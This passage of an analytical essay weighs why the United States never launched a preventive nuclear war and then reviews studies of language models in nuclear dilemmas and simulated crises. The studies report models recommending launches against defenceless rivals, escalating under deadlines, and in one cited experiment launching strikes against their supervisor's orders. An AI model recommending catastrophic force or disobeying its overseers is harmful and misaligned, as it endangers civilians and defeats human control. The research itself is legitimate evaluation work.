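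Fear of atomic retaliation was a weaker reason for restraint at this stage. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for its third until 28 December.

Truman was partly responsible for American military weakness. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the next budget, and even after cuts they said they needed $23.6 billion just to maintain their existing forces. Truman held to a ceiling of $15 billion, partly because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. A government that wanted a preventive war would have paid for the bombers it needed. A president who had already ruled out an attack had less reason to fix the shortage of bombs and aircraft, so the shortage and moral refusal are not entirely separate explanations of restraint. However, Truman also had ordinary reasons to save money, and his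 officials thought the Soviet Union was not looking for a war.

The belief that war was not coming is a separate explanation for restraint. The Office of Net Assessment study of preemption attributes the poor reception of preventive war partly to George Kennan's view that Stalin was no Hitler. A president who did not believe war was coming could turn down the proposal without deciding whether it was immoral or would work. Since every explanation except fear of retaliation predicts refusal in these years, the refusals of 1947 to 1950 are weak evidence of which mattered most.

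### When the United States was far ahead

The proposals of 1953 and 1954 are a better test, because the American arsenal had grown about tenfold in four years. In the spring of 1953 a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk global nuclear war. Field writes that Eisenhower considered and rejected this. An Air Force study made a similar argument in August. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the country consider "deliberately precipitating war with the Soviet Union in the near future". Eisenhower refused again, and that autumn he approved a policy paper that ruled out preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war".

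Weakness cannot easily explain these refusals. If a lack of bombs had been the main obstacle in 1949, Eisenhower, who had a large arsenal, should have been more receptive than Truman. The policy paper is also the best evidence for a norm against preventive war. It rejects such a war in general terms, and Eisenhower approved it despite having that arsenal and recent proposals to use it.

Other explanations remain possible, though. The West still lacked the ground forces to stop a Soviet advance across Europe. The Soviet Union tested an early type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, and European capitals were closer to its airfields than New York was. In March 1954 Churchill, prime minister again, wrote to Eisenhower that he had heard four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would obliterate several million people in London. Holloway adds that Eisenhower was convinced Soviet leaders did not want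 war, because it would endanger their hold on power. If Eisenhower therefore put the chance of a later war low enough, the simple calculation used to argue for attacking first would also have favored waiting.

The nuclear taboo explains less of the restraint than the norm against preventive war does. In February 1953 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the United States should consider using tactical atomic weapons in Korea. At the same meeting Dulles complained that the Soviets had succeeded in putting atomic weapons in a special category. In March Eisenhower said he and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on using them would have to be destroyed. He evidently did not share the taboo, but he recognised that it constrained him.

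A leader who rejects a norm can still be restrained by it if breaking it would lose him the support of people who accept it. When officials studied using the bomb in Korea, they worried about opposition from NATO allies and about how Asians would react to another atomic attack on an Asian people. But the norm was one of several reasons for restraint. Officials also found few good targets, since bombs would do little to dispersed troops and might kill friendly troops in close fighting.

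By the mid-1950s, fear was much stronger on both sides. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders over dinner that a country using modern weapons risked destroying itself, and that the winds would carry the effects of a major war across the northern hemisphere. This gave him a reason not to attack even if the Soviet Union could not fire back. Holloway thinks it then became common knowledge among the leaders that nuclear war was unacceptable.

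In the summer of 1961 the United States had a large lead in missiles, and Carl Kaysen, then working in the White House, made a first strike look less terrible than any earlier planner had. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memorandum of 5 September, Kaysen (1961) counted 88 points that the first wave would have to hit: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases where they could refuel or stage, and 16 points at missile sites. Some aircraft could hit two targets, so 41 bombers might be enough if they all arrived within 15 minutes. If a quarter were lost on the way, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace, flying low and spread out to avoid detection. Kaysen thought the initial raid would probably kill little more than half a million Soviet people, whereas the existing war plan would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population.

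He also listed ways the raid could fail. Soviet radar might detect it in time for most of the force to launch, American intelligence might have missed some missile sites, and missile submarines might be at sea.

But Kaysen wanted the raid as an alternative if Soviet troops had defeated an American ground advance over Berlin, not as a preventive war. That defeat never happened, so Kennedy's not ordering the raid is weaker evidence of moral restraint than it seems. It is evidence that he did not take advantage of the Soviet weakness, at a time when even a few surviving Soviet weapons could have destroyed New York and Chicago.

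Later restraint is easier to explain without norms. By 1965 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had settled on a force that could absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Once the Soviet Union could do comparable damage in return, even a wholly selfish government had enough reason not to attack.

### How strong the temptation was

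The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the pull towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars realised. In a set of reviews of his essays (Jervis, Betts and colleagues 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), the political scientist Richard Betts notes that Trachtenberg once thought otherwise but admitted that his own research had proved him wrong about how common the motive was. Field likewise found that support for striking first went far beyond a fringe, and that three members of another official panel, the Gaither Committee, raised the idea again in 1957. According to the Office of Net Assessment study, however, the idea never got a serious hearing.

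The disagreement is partly about what counts as preventive war. Betts thinks Trachtenberg gives too little weight to the difference between preemptive and preventive war. Another reviewer, the historian Jost Dülffer, regards preemption as only a secondary option in American policy before 2001. But the proposals of 1953 and 1954 were preventive by any definition, and they came from official bodies.

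If Trachtenberg is right, neither norm made preventive war unthinkable in the 1950s, because experienced officials kept proposing it in writing. A norm may still have kept presidents from agreeing. Robert Jervis, who introduced the reviews, doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg supposes, since they often improvise under pressure and follow contradictory policies. If so, Truman in 1950, Eisenhower in 1954 and Kennedy in 1961 may have refused for different reasons.

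### The plan the same governments approved

Late in 1960, with Eisenhower's support, the Defense Department approved the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. It took effect under Kennedy on 1 April 1961 and was the first plan to combine the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, shows from declassified documents that it had a retaliatory option and a preemptive one, for use if intelligence gave warning of a Soviet attack.

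Field counted 3,423 weapons in the full preemptive option. The documents that Burr collected describe more than 3,200 weapons on 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The targets included at least 130 cities. The estimates of 285 million dead and 40 million injured come from the writer Fred Kaplan, who took notes from Navy files in 1981 before the Navy closed them again.

A 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs gives a lower total of 212 million, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. That total includes 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, a share close to Kaysen's 54 per cent. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) notes that the government has never declassified any version of the SIOP, so all of these figures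 come from related papers. They are probably too low, since Kaysen's, for example, covered only deaths in the first 72 hours.

The plan was also wasteful by its own standards. It would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked in 1945. It also put all the communist countries on a single list, so millions of Chinese civilians could have died because of a decision in Moscow. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that even a communist country that had stayed out of the war would be attacked.

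Eisenhower had moral misgivings. In November 1958, after officials briefed him on a study that assigned a weapon to every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, he said there was obviously "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. He asked for a more economical set of targets. When he saw the first report on the SIOP-62 war plan, he said that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". According to the National Security Archive, McNamara soon complained about the plan's "fantastic" levels of fallout. Eisenhower's administration still approved the plan, and Kennedy's took it over, though Kennedy and McNamara had it revised to add more options.

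The norm against preventive war limited when the United States would attack but did very little to limit how many people it would kill. It also left a president dependent on accurate warning of an attack. Kaysen considered what would happen if a president launched the bombers on a false alarm. They would take about six hours to reach the line where they had to turn back or go on, and would need about eight hours after returning before they could take off again, so a recall would leave the country with a weaker force in the middle of a crisis. Kaysen feared that officials would therefore be inclined to deny that any alarm was false once the bombers were in the air, which could have led a president who would never have chosen preventive war to start one by mistake.

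### Inhibition in war games

War games offer some evidence about what officials would have done in crises that never happened. In September 1961, the month of Kaysen's memorandum, Schelling ran war games at Camp David with teams of American strategists, including Kaysen, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger. According to Field, the players showed striking inhibitions against using nuclear weapons, even on a small scale. Kaysen had just drafted a plan for a first strike, so the ability to plan an attack evidently did not make these men eager to use nuclear weapons, even in a game.

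Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined declassified records of many such games in which senior American officials took part. The players held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation. They also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Avoiding retaliation and preferring conventional weapons are practical reasons. The concern about reputation is consistent with a norm, but as with Eisenhower's complaint about the taboo, a player could fear other people's disapproval without sharing it.

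Stated reasons may also understate moral ones. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of the political and military games that RAND ran in the 1950s, finds that many of the organisation's analysts had fled or lived through the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly. Such analysts might well have had moral objections to a nuclear option but argued against it in technical terms, because that was how their colleagues argued. This makes it hard to measure a norm by counting the moral arguments in a transcript.

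An obvious weakness of the games is that no lives were at stake. Players might have been more careful in a real crisis, or more reckless if soldiers were already dying. Still, unlike respondents in opinion surveys, the players resembled the people who would have advised a president.

### What the public would accept

Surveys suggest that the taboo is much weaker among ordinary Americans. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Sagan and Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran that resembled Truman's situation in 1945. The United States could continue a ground war and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war. According to Sagan, quoted in The Harvard Crimson (2017), 60 per cent supported killing 100,000 Iranian civilians to save the soldiers.

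The scenario removes most of the other reasons for restraint. The United States is going to win, Iran started the fighting and has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the bomb is expected to work. The number of people who still refuse is therefore a rough guide to how much a norm restrains people when fear and weakness do not, although some may refuse because they worry about encouraging other countries to use the bomb. Because Iran attacks first, the scenario tests the nuclear taboo, not the norm against preventive war.

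*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) presented variations of this scenario to 2,957 American adults, most of whom answered in September 2024. The researchers changed the number of American soldiers who would die in the ground war. When they gave no number, 13.8 per cent of respondents preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. This rose to 50 per cent when the number was 40,000. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

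Even with 40,000 soldiers at risk, support was lower than the 60 per cent Sagan reported for 20,000. Different samples or wording could explain this as easily as a stronger taboo. The newer sample came from an online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and most of its members had been to college. In both studies, however, a large share of people gave up their objection when enough American lives were at stake. Advocates of preventive war claimed that an attack would save millions of Americans, far more than in any of these scenarios.

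Support also depended on people's attitudes to punishment. The researchers asked people whether they held eight opinions, such as that murderers should face the death penalty and that some people deserve to suffer. Republicans supported the smaller strike more than twice as often as Democrats (43.5 against 20.6 per cent). But among those who held at least five of the eight opinions, the rates were almost identical, at 46.9 and 46.7 per cent.

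The most disturbing result is that the order in which people saw the options changed support for using a nuclear weapon by nearly eight percentage points. At first each person could choose only between the ground war and one nuclear strike, which would kill either 100,000 or 2 million people. Later everyone could choose the ground war or either strike. Among people who had first considered the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, almost all of it for the smaller strike. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had first considered the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent.

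Kaysen's memorandum invited a similar comparison. He wrote that the president's choice might be between the small raid and SIOP-62, not between attacking and holding back. The small raid would clearly have been better if those were the only options. But a president who had just been briefed on a plan to kill half the Soviet population might have accepted the raid's half a million deaths too readily, and forgotten that he could still choose not to attack.

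The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, which introduces Pauly's research, points out that the people who answer public opinion surveys do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their views may still influence those who do. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. The researchers varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike in several scenarios, including an Iranian chemical attack. Public support affected whether participants thought national leaders would order a strike.

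Public attitudes can also change. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) studied which messages reduce support for nuclear use. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, their research centre at Stanford, Americans' views shift with the arguments in press reports and how those reports present conflicting information. A norm that depends on which arguments people have heard recently may not last through a war.

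### One surviving history

All of the explanations predict that the United States would not start a nuclear war, so the fact that it didn't does not help us choose between them. It also doesn't show that restraint was reliable. Officials or advisers raised the idea of striking first at least seven times: in 1947, 1950, twice in 1953, and in 1954, 1957 and 1961. If the chance that a president would agree was 20 per cent each time, seven refusals in a row would still happen about 21 per cent of the time. If it was 35 per cent, they would happen about 5 per cent of the time.

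These figures wrongly treat the seven occasions as independent. Eisenhower was president for four of them, and his view in 1953 must have affected his answer in 1954. It may be more realistic to count three presidents, each either willing or unwilling. If 35 per cent of possible presidents would have been willing, there is a 27 per cent chance that three in a row would all have been unwilling.

The evidence also suffers from survivorship bias. A war on the scale planned in SIOP-62 would have left far fewer people to write its history, so historians were always likely to be studying a world in which restraint had held. They cannot compare it with worlds in which a more aggressive president took office or a commander believed a false alarm. Tannenwald herself accepts that luck played some part. Norms do not explain the cases in which a warning system happened to work or the person on duty happened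 to be calm.

The reasons people gave at the time, especially in private, are better evidence of why the United States held back than the fact that it did. In 1950 the National Security Council put military failure before morality as a reason against preventive war, while Truman's broadcast that year mentioned only the kind of country America was. An official who expects an attack to fail doesn't have to decide whether he would have rejected it on moral grounds alone.

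### What norms can claim

The Office of Net Assessment study concludes that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Silverstone also considers the norm decisive in the early Cold War. The evidence from the 1940s does not support such strong claims, because the Joint Chiefs expected in their own plan to lose Western Europe, and so weakness could also explain American restraint. The evidence for the norm is better in 1953 and 1954, when the United States had many more bombs and Eisenhower still ruled out preventive war in general terms.

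The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* contrasts NSC-68's statement that preventive war "would be repugnant to many Americans" with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Congress authorised by large majorities and the public consistently supported. Silverstone thinks the norm against preventive war had lost its force by then. But Iraq could not occupy Western Europe or destroy New York, so American weakness and fear during the Cold War also explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not the Soviet Union. If the norm was as strong in 2003 as it had been in 1950, it was not enough to stop a war that seemed to carry little risk.

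In the early Cold War, the norm against preventive war probably made such a war harder to advocate in public and gave presidents a simple rule to follow when their advisers disagreed about the odds. Presidents still planned to use nuclear weapons first if war seemed imminent. Whether the norm alone would have prevented an attack on the Soviet Union is unknown, because no president ever had a plan that promised certain victory with few losses.

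## What language models choose in dilemmas and simulated crises

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine large language models (LLMs) an option that no president had, a nuclear attack that was certain to succeed and could not bring retaliation. LLMs are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Most of the nine usually recommended attacking.

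Each model advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. According to the prompt (the model's written instructions), Alpha's leaders expected to win, which meant controlling more of the resource than Beta at the end. The prompt contained nothing about civilians, ethics or suffering. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, so the model made only one decision, in the tenth and last round, when it chose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch that would eliminate Beta).

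In one version Alpha was losing, with 10 per cent of the resource to Beta's 55. In another each had 30 per cent, and in a third Alpha was winning by 55 to 10. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in each of four languages, all on 1 March 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model recommended a launch. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google makes Gemini and OpenAI makes GPT.

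| Model | English, losing | English, tied | English, winning | Japanese, winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
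| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Touchent treats launching as the best move in every version because it wins without risk. By the printed rules, though, Alpha often had another safe way to win. A side gained ground only if it chose a higher level than the other, and Beta could go no higher than 8. When Alpha was winning, level 8 was enough to protect its lead. When the sides were tied, Alpha could apparently have chosen level 9 (arming its weapons) a second time, which would have gained it at least 5 points whatever Beta did. Alpha needed to launch only when it was losing, yet GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run of all three versions.

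The models' explanations contain the mistake. In one run of the winning version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that Alpha had already won on points, then recommended launching because "the mission is to maximize control", although its instructions had asked only for more control than Beta. In another run it called launching the dominant strategy, although level 8 would have won just as surely. GPT-5.2, reasoning in Japanese, observed that the game set no penalty for launching. The simple calculation for preventive war also leaves out any such penalty.

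### A change of language

Switching the prompt from English to Japanese made the Claude models much more cautious. It had the same effect on Gemini Pro 3.1 when Alpha was winning, but little effect on the models that nearly always launched. Touchent then varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the version in which Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, the model recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent.

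Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so its word choices may explain part of the original effect. Those choices can't explain the fall from 93 to 37 per cent, because the game description was the same English text both times. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on victims, and that models draw on that writing when they reason in Japanese. But the models hardly ever mentioned Hiroshima, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training text.

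The English result is at least as troubling, because a government using this model could get opposite advice on nuclear war by adding an instruction unrelated to war. Without any instruction about language, Sonnet recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs. Telling it to do all its analysis in English, which it presumably did anyway, more than doubled that rate.

### Advice for real countries

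In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got far more cautious recommendations from some of the same models. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which asked how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. The researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's role. In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses across all the scenarios.

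Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of responses depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Touchent's test, Gemini recommended a launch in every English run when Alpha was losing or tied. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the eight models, and no escalation 58 per cent of the time. Touchent told the models to win, ruled out retaliation, described the exercise as a game theory simulation and set the models to reason only briefly. The benchmark's scenarios came from scholarship and records of real crises. Neither study changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them explains the difference.

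Jensen and colleagues tested one kind of pressure by adding a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together these raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. The other five models did not change significantly. The added sentences did not bring launch rates in this format close to Touchent's.

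The identity of the country mattered more. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31.1 per cent of recommendations to North Korea, 19.9 per cent of those to Pakistan and about 10 per cent of those to the United States. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models may be basing their recommendations on how their training text describes each state's likely behaviour. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, and Pakistan does threaten early use. But a government deciding what to do is poorly served by advice based on its reputation.

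An earlier benchmark from much the same team gave a different ranking of countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, made by swapping countries in 400 scenarios about conventional conflict, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B were significantly more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The two benchmarks covered different kinds of force and tested different models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a finding about how models treat a country may not hold for other models and questions.

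The advice in the 2026 benchmark was also unstable. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Human advisers disagree with one another too, and their own advice may change from one day to the next. Without human answers to the same questions, the benchmark can't show whether the models are less reliable than people.

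### Models as national leaders

In other experiments, the models played leaders instead of advising them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-player games as leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Before choosing, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's move. It also announced what it intended to do, but could then do something else.

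In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Two of the higher levels are threats against cities, so perhaps neither side fired a weapon in some of these games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the simulation's random accidents raised it to all-out war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own decisions.

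The accidents suggest how dangerous it is to stop just short of war. Each action at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating further than the model had chosen. If the chance is 10 per cent, a side that spends ten turns at these levels has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Schelling described this risk when he compared brinkmanship to a slippery slope.

Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only a quarter of the 268 such actions.

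### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models in scenarios without a deadline. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used far more force. In one scenario, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win a mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on that turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

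This resembles the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where players have no later rounds to consider. But a known end was not enough by itself to cause escalation. In the games without a deadline, the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest. One game of GPT-5.2 against itself lasted all 40, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one side slowly lost territory throughout. A player reasoning only from the number of turns left should have escalated there too. GPT-5.2's play seems to have changed because a prompt described the deadline as decisive.

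Payne acknowledges that the wording of the deadline may not be the whole explanation either, because scenarios with deadlines differed from the rest in other ways. Two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the country or its government with destruction.

Claude and Gemini had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 and were slow to adjust when its behavior changed. Each failed to forecast the nuclear escalation that defeated it. Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's many empty warnings might hide a real attack, but then predicted another threat.

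### Rules that reward escalation

The rules of Payne's game gave any player who wanted to win a reason to escalate. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not lower the score. One side's gain in territory was the other's loss, so the contest was close to zero-sum.

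Some of the prompts also encouraged nuclear use. According to one, the side striking first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". According to another, the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason", but a government facing destruction has to consider every option.

Payne finds it alarming that no model made a concession, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind. This is less surprising given that the scoring was zero-sum, so a concession could only help the opponent. The finding would mean much more in a game where both sides could do better by stopping.

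Models given the same prompt still made different choices. In the scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack, Gemini launched an all-out war by the fourth turn. Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It wrote that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it might start the war it was trying to prevent. Kaysen had worried about the same danger in 1961. Claude later escalated step by step and won.

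### Older models

Earlier studies also found that language models tend to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented nations. Even in neutral scenarios, every model except GPT-4 did little to de-escalate, whereas people in comparable war games tend to be more cautious. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated significantly at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

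The same paper describes a 2025 experiment with 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. Stronger reasoning did not make catastrophic choices less likely, and models launched nuclear strikes even against their supervisor's orders.

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). The war game simulated a crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. How aggressive the models were depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or just name the team's decisions, so Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts is too simple. In the written discussions, the simulated players hardly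 engaged with one another, and their backgrounds made no difference to what they chose. Real teams of advisers argue, and a simulation that leaves out those arguments may miss much of what restrains them.

All of these models were out of date by October 2026. GPT-4 was several generations old, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each released newer models than the ones that Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues tested earlier that year. The results may not apply to newer models, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies between generations of models as well as between developers.

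### Repeated dilemmas

A plain prisoner's dilemma has no countries or weapons, so it is easier to tell what a model is responding to. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games with a fixed number of rounds. The models did particularly well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games that reward self-interest, and worse in games that require coordination.

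The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the other player went back to cooperating. This is Nash's grim trigger, which works badly against someone who sometimes defects for reasons other than greed. If John Williams had played this way against Armen Alchian in 1950, he would have stopped cooperating for good after Alchian's first defection.

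GPT-4 was just as rigid in a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. People usually learn to take turns, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round.

Other models cooperate far more than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models that kept the same partner with people and models whose partners changed. These are some of the cooperation rates:

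| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

The human figures fit the older experiments, but most of the models did not seem to cooperate more with partners they would meet again. Qwen cooperated in every round with everyone, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, who had less chance to reward it. Calculations about the future probably do not explain why these models cooperated.

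For the models, the cooperative choice was labelled "B", so a model that always answers "B" might favour that letter rather than be cooperating out of goodwill. Llama 4 Maverick showed a similar habit in the nuclear benchmark's questions about arms control, where it picked the option listed second 65 per cent of the time. Researchers can rule this out by changing the labels and their order.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, found more sensitivity to the future in nearly 32,000 decisions from tournaments of the repeated dilemma. In explaining their choices, the models discussed how long the game might last and what kind of opponent they faced. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and punished defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, even against hostile opponents, where this badly hurt their results. Payne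 sees the same tendencies in his crisis games. GPT-5.2's restraint in the scenarios without deadlines fits that pattern, but its play under a deadline does not.

Models may also be slow to detect that an opponent has changed. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played against 240 standard strategies and did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit-for-tat. But when the researchers swapped the opponent's strategy mid-game, people adjusted about 24.5 rounds sooner than the models. Claude and Gemini made a similar mistake about GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated crises, where they had only a few turns to correct it.

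### More reasoning, less cooperation

Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) suggest that models built to reason at length cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where each member of a group can pay into a common fund or benefit from what the others pay without contributing.

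This result would be expected if models cooperated out of habit and reasoning revealed the advantage of defecting. Touchent's experiment also fits this explanation, since telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse the problem in English made it much more likely to recommend a launch. But telling it to analyse the problem in Japanese had a far weaker effect, so what the reasoning takes into account must matter as well as the amount of reasoning.

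People who play the prisoner's dilemma many times also learn to defect earlier, but they learn this gradually, from their own losses. A model that works out the argument for defecting before its first move skips this gradual learning. If two governments relied on such models, neither might ever try the cooperation that Alchian and Williams reached without planning to.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model. A circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job, and this one keeps the model from playing the equilibrium. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a rational agent maximising its own payoff and that the equilibrium was for both players to defect. They also told it that mutual cooperation was better for both, so the prompt gave reasons for either choice, and they acknowledge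 that this complicates their results.

Nash's objection to the 1950 experiment applies here too. The prompt spoke of "many rounds", and with no announced end, cooperation can be an equilibrium as well. Mutual cooperation paid 3 in this game, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector 5. Against the grim trigger, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of another round. That holds whenever *p* is at least ½. A model that cooperates under these conditions may be ignoring the equilibrium of a single round, but it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

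### Logic, imitation or training

Strategic logic explains only part of what the models did. They use its vocabulary fluently, and GPT-5.2's nuclear strike on the last turn of the mining game makes sense if only winning matters. But a model following that logic would not launch when it had already won, and it would treat a partner it will meet again differently from one it won't.

Payne's games provide better evidence of imitation. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted. In James Fearon's model, the declining state has a motive to act early, while the rising state gains by waiting. Yet Claude made the argument when it was the rising power, and quoted the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. It seems to have taken the idea from its prompt rather than from its situation.

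Rivera and colleagues also suggested, but did not test, that the models may escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they stop. If that is right, the models learned from a literature that Schelling and his colleagues began. But all large models were presumably trained on much of that literature, and they still behaved very differently from one another in identical scenarios.

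Those differences may come from later training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers those people prefer. Claude threatened cities in most of its 14 games but never attacked them. GPT-5.2 kept specifying that its nuclear strikes should avoid population centres. Payne suspects that training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. He says he can't prove this without access to OpenAI's methods.

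In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 recommended eliminating a defenceless country in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version and language, so any restraint it learned in training did not carry over. A tendency that disappears when the prompt leaves out the victims can't restrain a model the way a norm restrained presidents.

### What the written reasoning can show

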